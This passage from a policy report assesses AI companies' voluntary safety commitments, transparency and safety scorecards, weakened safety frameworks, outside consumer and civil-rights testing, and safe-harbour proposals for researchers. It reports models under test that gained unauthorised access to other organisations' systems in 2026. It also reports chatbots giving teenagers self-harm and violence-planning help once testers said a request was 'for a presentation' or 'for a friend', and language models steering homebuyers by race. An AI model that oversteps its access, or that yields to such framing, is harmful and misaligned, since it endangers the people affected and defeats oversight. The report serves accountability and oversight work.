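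Companies scored lowest on security for model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results because they give Palantir zero in one place and full marks in the other. On either count, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero. Companies averaged 34% on the promise to help outsiders find and report flaws, and half scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

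A score of zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. Apart from the promise of public reports, the 2023 pledges did not commit companies to publish proof of compliance. A company might protect its model weights very well without disclosing how, since a detailed description could help a thief. Some of the sixteen companies also had few weights to protect, because they mostly did not develop their own models.

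The method can be too generous as well. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even where the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-protection organisations, even though, as they note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company will therefore score badly if it doesn't publicise its good behaviour, and can score well despite behaving badly if it writes persuasively about the good things it does.

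Even a perfect score would not show that the pledges had changed anything, because a company may have been doing the same things before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, signatories publish a report on what they did to meet it. Anthropic already keeps a web page that matches each of its commitments to its actions. The September 2026 accord does not call for either a report or a page of this kind.

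### The fall in transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 questions about what each one discloses, from the data and computing power behind its main model to the tests it runs and how people use the product. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and gathered the evidence themselves for six, including Anthropic and xAI.

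The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in the latest edition, in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, each scored 14.

The fall in scores between 2024 and 2025 may overstate how much more secretive companies became. The researchers rewrote the questions for 2025 and made several of them more demanding, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also added four companies, including the two lowest scorers. But the results for companies in both editions are some evidence that secrecy did increase. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon fell by six or fewer. Tougher questions alone would not obviously produce such different falls. Some companies also stopped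 publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Much of the earlier improvement had come about because the index's researchers asked companies for reports. In 2024, companies responded by making new information public on an average of 16.6 questions each. That is a respectable result for a university project with no legal powers, but it also shows that a score depends partly on how much effort a company puts into answering.

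The 2025 results show that companies ran many tests on their models but often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. Only some let outsiders assess a model before release. None adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, although such overlap can inflate a model's scores.

OpenAI led the White House scorecard but came second to last among the six companies covered in all three editions of the transparency index. The two results are compatible because a company can keep a limited set of promises while becoming less open about everything else.

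The studies are not fully independent of each other, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both. A Stanford fellowship funded Bommasani's work on the White House study, and a Stanford research centre runs the transparency index. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. Bommasani reviewed Klyman's contributions separately.

### Grades from a campaigning organisation

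The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The evidence covered 37 indicators and ran up to 3 June 2026, before the summer's security incidents. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

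| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Most of the changes are small, and the summer edition used two more indicators than the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The clearest declines were DeepSeek's, from 1.02 to 0.47, and xAI's, from 1.17 to 0.65. Every company did poorly on existential safety, meaning its plans for preventing a catastrophe such as loss of control over a very capable system. The institute's highest grade in that area was a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI.

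The Future of Life Institute grades the companies and is also a party to the dispute over regulating them. It signed the September letter to the Senate, and in early 2026 it announced on its website a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which signed the same letter. The institute's largest known gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Elon Musk, whose company xAI now has an F, was an early donor.

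Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI. A panel of economists or software engineers might well have weighed the same evidence differently, though this does not make the grades wrong. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

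Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their business customers choose and add their own safeguards. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it does less to explain why Mistral, like xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not answer the institute's survey.

### Missing and late safety reports

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. By March 2025, only twelve of the twenty signatories had done so. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai), one of the original signatories, still had no published framework. The institute also urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. These failures were easy to find because anyone can check whether a framework has been published, and they resulted in a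 bad grade.

Google's case was less clear-cut. In 2023 the company promised to report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without such a report. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available.

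Google published a short report about three weeks after the launch, and several outside experts complained that it contained too little about safety. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring the commitments.

By calling the release experimental, Google had put off its own deadline while members of the public were already using the model. OpenAI gave a similar answer in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said the model was not a frontier model. Both companies may have kept to the wording of their promises, which cover significant releases or models beyond the existing frontier. But each company decides which of its releases qualify, and outsiders cannot use a report published after a launch to argue against launching.

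### Frameworks that changed after adoption

Companies can also weaken a framework after adopting it. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below their own thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make that decision depend on what competitors do.

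Under OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025, the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have actually changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI makes these judgements itself. The institute's reviewers also want the company to end its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisory group.

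Anthropic made one of the firmest promises. Its first framework, published in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, no longer committed the company to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

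This defence has some merit. If the most careful developer stops alone, the most capable models will soon come from less careful ones. The first frameworks were also partly guesswork, and three years of experience should have given some reason to revise them. Anthropic's new version commits the company to outside audits, and the institute raised the framework's grade from C+ to B- in the same edition in which it told the company to reverse its retreat on pausing.

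A promise that lapses when a competitor takes risks will fail under the competitive pressure it was meant to resist. The two hypothetical companies deciding whether to test their models faced the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have in effect said that they cannot accept limits that don't also bind their competitors. Critics can reasonably cite this as support for a rule that binds every developer.

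The public learned of these revisions because the companies published the new texts. That openness is valuable, but a company can still truthfully say it follows its framework while weakening that framework each year. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had similarly moved from prohibiting military work to gradually accepting it.

OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general is a useful comparison because a public official set its terms. It let the company restructure in October 2025 and required the nonprofit foundation that controls it to appoint, within a year, one more director who was not also on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, confirms that the foundation did so about six weeks before the deadline.

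The critics complain that only two of the foundation's eleven directors are now separate from the company, and judge that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but missed its purpose. A precise duty with a date makes it easy to verify whether a company kept its promise, as in this case, but the company may do exactly what the duty requires and no more.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' systems. The 2023 and 2024 commitments did not directly address such an event. The companies had promised to test for cyber dangers and to share safety information with governments and one another, but they had not promised to tell the public when a test went wrong. When they made the disclosures, California law already required large developers to report some serious safety incidents to the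 state.

| Company | How the incident came to light | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face announced in mid-July that an unidentified AI agent had broken into its systems | Said on 21 July that its models were responsible, and promised a technical report |
| Anthropic | OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records | Reported three incidents on 30 July and urged other developers to run similar searches |
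| Meta | Accounts differ on whether Meta or the press spoke first | Confirmed one incident in early August and promised a full retrospective |

The disclosures can be read as a success for voluntary reporting. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was behind the intrusion but not which model powered it. OpenAI identified itself about a week later. OpenAI (2026) said that a safety and security committee was overseeing its review, and that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour and publish both their findings and the terms of their engagement. Those terms determine what an assessor is free to look for and report.

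Anthropic's conduct is stronger evidence for this reading, since no victim had come forward. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this happened, or about one in 23,500 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic could have kept the incidents to itself and probably avoided a good deal of embarrassment.

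The order of events also supports a less favourable reading. OpenAI spoke only after Hugging Face had gone public and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI says its own security team noticed the unusual activity, but its statement does not give the date. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI would have come forward if Hugging Face had stayed silent.

OpenAI also decided how much to disclose. Fortune (2026) contrasted the 23-page report Hugging Face published in late July with the seven bullet points OpenAI added to its earlier statement. OpenAI had contributed to the longer report and said it would publish more after its review. OpenAI disclosed in its updates that the models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. On 5 August its researchers described further behaviour from before the breach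 that the company had not known about at the time.

Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, as Willison points out, but the company did not find it until July, so it could not have warned the affected organisation before then. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, says she was taken aback by how long the companies took to detect the behaviour, and that they had not been watching their models in real time.

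It is harder to establish whether Meta disclosed its incident voluntarily. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* presents the news as Meta's own disclosure, made on the evening of 5 August. Osmonbekov says the technology news site *The Information* reported it first, on 6 August, and Meta then confirmed it. If the press did report it first, Meta's disclosure is a weaker example of voluntary reporting.

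Together, the three cases are fair evidence that some developers will admit to serious failures they know about, at least when a rival has just done the same. They give little reason to think that developers will reliably notice such failures. Voluntary reporting cannot reveal an incident that the company has missed, and no commitment required the other developers to search their records as Anthropic did.

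The number of reported incidents is also a bad guide to which company is safest. A company that had searched less thoroughly than Anthropic would have fewer incidents to disclose and would look better. The scorecards have the same problem, because their evidence depends on what each company is willing to produce. The figures would be far more useful if every developer had to search in a comparable way and publish the number of test runs it examined.

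Customers appear to have noticed. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst who advises on business technology, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models and that security was becoming more important when companies chose suppliers. This helps the case for voluntary oversight, because a developer with a poor safety record can lose business. But that risk also gives developers a reason not to look hard for incidents they haven't yet detected.

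The incidents also complicate the critics' position, because several involved outside testers. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its three incidents to a misunderstanding with the testing company Irregular that left the test environment connected to the internet. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by the same firm. Both explanations come from the developers, which have an interest in sharing the blame.

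On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. More independent testing would mean more organisations running powerful models with their safeguards turned off, so any law that requires it would need to set security standards for testers as well as developers.

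### What insiders can add

Employees sometimes know about broken promises that no published document would reveal. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024, the magazine *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had never kept this promise, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work.

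Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Sam Altman replied, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

In the White House scorecard, which covered the same period, OpenAI received the point for advancing AI safety research. It deserved the point under the rules because it had published plenty of such research, but the rules provided no way to detect a shortfall in computing power. The insiders' account is also limited, because the four years had barely begun and outsiders have no record of OpenAI's computing use to check it against.

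Accounts like these deserve different amounts of trust. Someone who attended a meeting or kept the emails is a better witness than someone who heard about it afterwards. People who have resigned or lost their jobs may hold a grudge, but they are often the only ones free to talk. An account is more credible when several people independently tell the same story, or when a warning came before the event it concerned and so cannot be dismissed as hindsight. For that reason, the *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face hack would be especially damaging if records of those concerns confirm it.

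Companies can also deter staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. After the news site Vox exposed the practice, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former employees from the terms. The Future of Life Institute rates Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Where staff face such penalties, their silence is weak evidence that a company is keeping its promises.

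## Tests that consumer and civil-rights groups run on released products

Outside groups can check some of a company's promises without relying on its documents or staff. They buy or sign up for the product and see what it does. Testers usually pose as ordinary users and send requests written beforehand. They label each answer by a criterion, such as whether it could lead to an injury, and count the failures. To test for discrimination, they send requests that differ in only one detail, such as the customer's race, and compare the answers.

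This is black-box testing, so it is fairly cheap and doesn't need the company's cooperation. Its weak point is that the testers choose both the requests and the definition of a failure, and many of them campaign for regulation. Readers learn little from a headline figure such as "53% of answers were harmful" unless they know what the testers asked.

### Voice cloning

In the simplest tests, groups check whether a product has a safeguard at all. Voice-cloning software imitates a person's speech from a recording, and scammers have used it to pose as relatives in distress. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* announced an assessment of six companies' products and concluded that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

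The testers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio. According to IT Brew (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the legal right to the voice. Descript asked for a recorded consent statement, which Consumer Reports thought a user could easily get round. Resemble AI's protection was also somewhat better, but not foolproof.

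One successful clone is enough to show that the tick-box does not stop anyone who is willing to lie, though it doesn't show how many fraudsters use these six products. Consumer Reports argued that selling such tools with minimal safeguards may already break consumer-protection law, and it asked regulators to enforce that law more strongly.

### Chatbots and teenagers

A chatbot can refuse a request one day and answer it the next, so testers have to count how often it answers. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers invented three American 13-year-olds, one depressed, one fixated on losing weight and one curious about alcohol and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each, opened ChatGPT accounts for them and recorded conversations of up to two hours. Within two minutes, ChatGPT had given one of them advice on self-harm and another a plan for getting drunk.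 When it refused a request, the researchers could get an answer by saying it was "for a presentation" or "for a friend".

The researchers then sent each of the 60 prompts to GPT-4o 20 times through its developer interface. This was the same model they had used in the recorded conversations. They judged 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) harmful. Of those, 297 also suggested a follow-up, and some of the suggestions encouraged the user to go further.

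Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. In a story carried by PBS, they found that the chatbot typically warned against risky behaviour and then gave detailed, personalised plans anyway. OpenAI replied that it was still working on the problem.

The recordings are strong evidence that the safeguards could fail badly for a child who asked directly. The 53% figure is weaker evidence because it comes from only 60 prompts, and a milder set would have produced a lower percentage. Repeating a prompt 20 times shows how consistently the model answers it but doesn't broaden the sample. The developers' interface may also lack protections that a company builds into its app. In an audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), ChatGPT's app gave safer results than the developers' interface, but the two ran different models, so the auditors could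 not tell whether the app's protections or the model caused the difference.

In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate compared 120 answers from GPT-4o with 120 from its successor, GPT-5. It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful and 52 of GPT-4o's, Futurism reports. Imran Ahmed, the group's chief executive, said that OpenAI had delivered an "upgrade" that generated even more potential harm. The gap is too small to firmly support that claim, because chance alone would produce one at least this large about 15% of the time if each answer counts as an independent trial. The results do give reason to doubt that GPT-5 was any safer on these prompts.

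OpenAI objected that the retest missed changes the company had made early that month. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that an update on 3 October, prepared with more than 170 mental-health experts, had cut answers that fell short of the company's own standards by 65–80%. Both sides could be right, because they tested different versions of the product and defined a bad answer differently.

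Testing several products with the same prompts and the same definition avoids part of this problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots this way in November and December 2025. Testers posed as 13-year-old boys and worked through 18 scenarios in which the user seemed to be planning violence, such as a school shooting or the bombing of a synagogue. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, eight of the ten were willing to help. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the user.

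Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* described the findings as apparently limited in scope and statistical rigour, which is fair for a set of 18 scenarios. Claude's refusals are still useful evidence, because they make it hard for a rival developer to argue that nobody knows how to build a chatbot that refuses to help plan violence.

The results came out in March 2026, and The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* (2026) reported the companies' replies. Meta said it had put in a fix but didn't specify it. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests, and Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers.

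Bad publicity can also get a product withdrawn. In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, had told testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual fetishes with them. OpenAI cut off the bear's maker, FoloToy, which stopped selling it. Within weeks FoloToy had reviewed the bear itself and put it back on sale. The testing got the bear withdrawn quickly and without a new law, but the manufacturer decided when it was safe enough to return.

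The best-designed of the chatbot tests is a before-and-after comparison by Common Sense Media. In July and early August 2026, its testers ran a full set of teen tests on ChatGPT. On 18 August, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of protections that switch on for users aged 13 to 17. The testers then confirmed that their accounts had the new mode and sent the same prompts again from the same kinds of accounts, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. They tested more than 4,000 prompts in total.

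The comparison is useful because parents would want to know what the new mode changed. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense, who said the announcement leads parents to expect a chatbot that alerts them when a child is in trouble, does not act like a friend, and teaches instead of doing the homework. Torney said the new version behaved much like the old one in all three respects.

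Some of ChatGPT's protections worked in the tests reported in Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play, and when testers described a danger from another person, it directed them to a trusted adult 94% of the time. But it failed to make more than one in four of the referrals that testers thought a mental-health crisis warranted. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts went out only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen mode, even after the tester claimed to be 13.

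OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before its parental controls were fully active. This is a serious objection to the finding about alerts. A new test on accounts where both sides agree the controls are active could settle it. The objection matters much less for the findings about what the chatbot said to a teenager in crisis. Bot Mutiny, relaying a TechCrunch report, notes that OpenAI did not explain how the objection affected the findings on friend-like behaviour.

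Common Sense signed the September letter to the Senate, so it has taken a side in the dispute. Its testing institute also takes money from industry, including makers of some of the products it rates, but says it keeps complete editorial independence. The group's rating of the best-known chatbot as an "unacceptable risk" suggests that it isn't only trying to please its funders.

In November 2026, the group behind *Fake Friend* reported that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all the cases where a simulated child appeared to be in crisis. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm. A second group reaching the same result on alerts makes OpenAI's explanation less convincing, though much depends on when the group ran its tests and how old its accounts were. The group also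 judged 41% of ChatGPT's answers to simulated children harmful, and 82% once testers used simple tricks to get round refusals. The 41% is evidence of improvement on the earlier 53% only if the prompts were comparable.

Oregon sued OpenAI the same month, accusing it of endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety. The group says *Fake Friend* is helping the state's case. Parental alerts are a specific promise to customers, so a test showing that they don't arrive is the kind of evidence a deception case needs.

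### A matched-pair test for racial steering

Counting harmful answers works when most people would agree that an answer is bad. But a list of five neighbourhoods is harmless in itself, and is discriminatory only if a similar customer of another race would have received a different list. Fair-housing groups have long tested estate agents by sending them two buyers with similar backgrounds and needs but different races, then comparing the recommendations. The Fair Housing Act forbids steering, which means guiding buyers towards or away from an area because of their race.

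*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to seven language models for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights organisation. It built on *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2024), an audit that put 168,000 prompts to GPT-4 and found that the model steered minority home-seekers towards neighbourhoods with fewer opportunities.

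In the newer test, the model had to act as an experienced estate agent in a named city and suggest five zip codes for a homebuyer moving from another state. The prompts described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or White, or did not state a race, and were otherwise worded the same.

The researchers wrote nine versions of the request. One was bare, and four added a set of wishes, such as a quiet area with good schools and nearby parks. The other four repeated those wishes and also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities before answering. They ran each version 20 times for every pairing of four buyer descriptions with four cities (Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York). This produced 2,880 answers per model, or 20,160 for all seven.

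Repeating the prompts matters because a language model can give different answers to the same question, so a single mismatched pair could be chance. If the answers differ consistently, the buyer's race must be the cause, because nothing else in the prompt changed. Human testers can never match each other this exactly, since they differ in manner and visit the agent at different times. The comparison does not explain why race changes the model's answers or show that any real buyer missed out on a home.

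To measure steering, Samad and colleagues correlated how often each model recommended a zip code with the share of its residents who belonged to the buyer's group. For Black buyers, a correlation of 1 would mean that the model always favoured zip codes with a larger share of Black residents, zero would mean no pattern, and a negative figure would mean that it favoured areas with fewer Black residents. With the bare request in Los Angeles, the correlation for Black buyers was 0.90 on Mistral Large, 0.60 on GPT-4o and 0.57 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other four models showed no statistically significant pattern there.

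Seven models and four cities make 28 combinations for each group of buyers. The table shows in how many of these the model significantly favoured zip codes with more members of the buyer's own group ("towards") or fewer ("away").

| Buyer | Bare request | With the buyer's wishes | With wishes and inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 towards, 0 away | 6 towards, 2 away | 5 towards, 0 away |
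| Hispanic | 5 towards, 1 away | 1 towards, 5 away | 1 towards, 4 away |
| White | 6 towards, 0 away | 10 towards, 1 away | 10 towards, 0 away |

With the bare request, 18 of the 84 results were significant, compared with about four expected by chance. The models therefore responded to place and race in a patterned way, though most combinations showed no significant effect. Samad and colleagues write that, under the bare request, at least one model in every city steered buyers towards their own group. Their figures for Hispanic buyers in Houston contradict this, since the only significant result was Llama 3.1 steering them away.

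The researchers also made poor use of the matched design by calculating each correlation separately. A model that sends both White buyers and buyers of unstated race to the same mostly White areas has not treated the two groups differently. The direct comparisons between buyers are better evidence. In Chicago, the buyers were families who all wanted good schools, parks and a strong sense of safety. GPT-4o and Claude sent Black buyers to majority-Black zip codes on the South Side, many of which scored low on income, employment and similar measures. They sent Hispanic buyers, White buyers and buyers of unstated race mainly to the better-off North Side.

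Campaigners have since overstated the study's results. In a letter to Senate leaders, Common Cause and others (2026) wrote that leading models steer Black homebuyers to areas of lower economic opportunity, but only some models did so, and only in some places. In Houston, adding the buyer's wishes reversed the pattern for Black buyers on two models, and asking the models to infer priorities eliminated it.

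Samad and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their study. They tested older models with internet access switched off, and they stated the buyer's race outright, whereas in real use a chatbot might infer it from a name or earlier conversations. A property company may also add its own protection. Zillow says that when ChatGPT draws on its listings, a fair-housing filter checks neighbourhood descriptions before customers see them. The study did not test that combined product, so its results do not show whether the filter works.

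### How often, for how long and on which models

These tests measure how often a product fails on particular requests, but they can't show how common the harm is in real use, because only the company knows how many customers send similar requests. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, so the same share would now mean about 1.5 million people a week. No one outside the company knows how many of them get a dangerous answer, and the failure rate on scripted prompts could be far higher or lower than the rate in real conversations.

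Companies do release some figures, but they usually choose which ones. On the day Common Sense published its results, OpenAI said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on average in ChatGPT for Teens, and that fewer than 2% spend more than three hours in a row. The average is reassuring about the typical user but is little help in assessing the small group most likely to come to harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) calls for laws that would fill this gap by making companies publish data on harmful prompts and on how safeguards perform in real use.

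Results also go out of date. A company can answer almost any finding by saying that it has since changed the product, as OpenAI and Google did, and this will often be true. Repeating the test after each major update would address this, but few nonprofits can afford to do that for every product. Publishing the prompts lets others repeat the work, but it also lets a developer fix those particular answers without fixing the general weakness. Testers could withhold some prompts for this reason, but their results would then be harder to check.

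Customers also cannot test unreleased models. Testing through any number of ChatGPT accounts would not have revealed the summer's break-ins, which happened while developers and their contractors were running tests.

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing. It concluded that voluntary commitments had been largely ineffective against the harms of social media, but also warned of the risks of passing untested policies while the evidence is still developing.

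### Why testers want a safe harbour

Many of these tests break the product's rules. A researcher who registers as a 13-year-old gives a false date of birth. OpenAI's terms forbid bypassing its safety measures, and a tester arguably does that by claiming a dangerous request is for a presentation. The company could sue the researcher or close the account halfway through the study.

The risk of prosecution in the United States has shrunk. In 2020 a federal court held that breaking a website's terms of service was not in itself a crime under the federal computer-fraud law, in a case involving researchers who wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to test them for discrimination. The Supreme Court read that law narrowly in another case a year later, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy concerns security flaws,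 so it offers less reassurance to someone testing for racial bias.

Account bans and civil lawsuits are the more realistic threat. The image company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who had been showing that its software could reproduce frames from well-known films. X, Elon Musk's social network, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over research into hate speech on the platform, alleging among other things that the group had breached X's terms by collecting data. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. A smaller organisation might have dropped the research rather than pay for a defence.

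That same month, Shayne Longpre of MIT, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, Kevin Klyman of Stanford and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). The legal part of the proposal is a promise by companies not to sue people who test their products in good faith, report flaws responsibly and respect users' privacy. The technical part is a promise not to suspend those people's accounts for doing so. More than 100 researchers, lawyers, journalists and others signed an open letter in support.

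Companies reasonably worry about the technical part, because a criminal looking for dangerous information can also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, and that people who lose their accounts should have a fair appeal. The protection would not cover anyone who misused the answers. These measures would not stop every impostor, but an impostor gains little from a promise not to sue, and a company could still block the most dangerous answers for everyone.

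Companies and governments have adopted parts of the idea. Several large developers promise not to sue people who report security flaws, and some pay outsiders to find ways around a model's safeguards. But the company decides which flaws qualify, and racial differences in housing advice may not. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a proposed exemption for AI safety and bias research from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because it thought the researchers' main obstacles were other things, such as account bans and terms of service.

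The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against outside evaluators who meet certain conditions. But the chapter deals with severe risks from the most advanced models, so it probably wouldn't protect a consumer group testing a talking toy or a voice-cloning app.

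### The dispute over which harms get tested

The letter that cited the housing study shows how far the civil-rights groups' agenda differs from that of the AI-safety groups. Nine organisations, including the Leadership Conference, the Legal Defense Fund and UnidosUS, sent it on 14 September 2026. Two days later, twenty organisations wrote to the Senate about catastrophic risk. Common Cause was the only group to sign both letters.

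The nine groups objected to a section of a digital-assets bill that would let financial firms seek exemptions from existing law while they tried out AI. Their urgent concern was keeping existing civil-rights laws in force. They warned that a firm could keep its immunity from enforcement even if evidence showed that it had unlawfully refused mortgages to Black applicants. The bill would also stop agencies from naming participating firms in their reports to Congress, which would make discrimination harder for outsiders to detect.

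The accord signed two weeks later names hacking and biological and chemical threats but not discrimination or harm to children, so an auditor could carry it out faithfully without running a test like those of Samad and colleagues or Common Sense. For civil-rights groups, this leaves out harms that people already suffer. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment-discrimination law, argues in Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues' *Our Tech, Our Future* that automated systems now influence hiring, firing and pay, and can repeat past discrimination because they learn from historical data.

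A defender of the accord can reply that one document need not cover everything. An expert in biological weapons is unlikely to be an expert in mortgage lending, and an audit that tried to cover both might do neither well. Discrimination law also already applies. An estate agent who steers a buyer on a chatbot's advice is still accountable under the Fair Housing Act, and Burrows stresses that hiring tools must comply with existing law. Some places have added rules for particular uses. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

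This reply works where the other rules exist and someone enforces them, which has become less certain in housing. Samad and colleagues note that in 2026 the federal housing department proposed to withdraw its rule on disparate impact, the principle that a policy can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others without sufficient justification, even if it never mentions race. The principle matters for AI because a model can infer race from a name or an address. Samad and colleagues also point out that human agents have licences and legal duties, while a buyer who gets advice directly from a chatbot has no similar recourse.

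Separate rules also leave a practical gap between the developer and the business that uses its model. An estate agency can stop using a chatbot that steers its customers, but it cannot retrain the model, and it may never run enough matched requests to notice the problem. The developer could run those requests and retrain the model. The housing study needed 20,160 answers, about a seventh of the number of test runs that Anthropic searched for break-ins in July. A company could ask its outside auditor for such a test, but the accord does not require it to.

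## What independent testing of advanced models requires

Tests through ordinary accounts could not have revealed the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment and monitoring that let its models break into Hugging Face. An assessor checking for such weaknesses needs access inside the company, enough time and computing power, and agreed criteria for judging the results. The public will learn little unless the assessor can publish the findings, and the company may not change its practices unless it has to respond to them.

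### What each kind of access reveals

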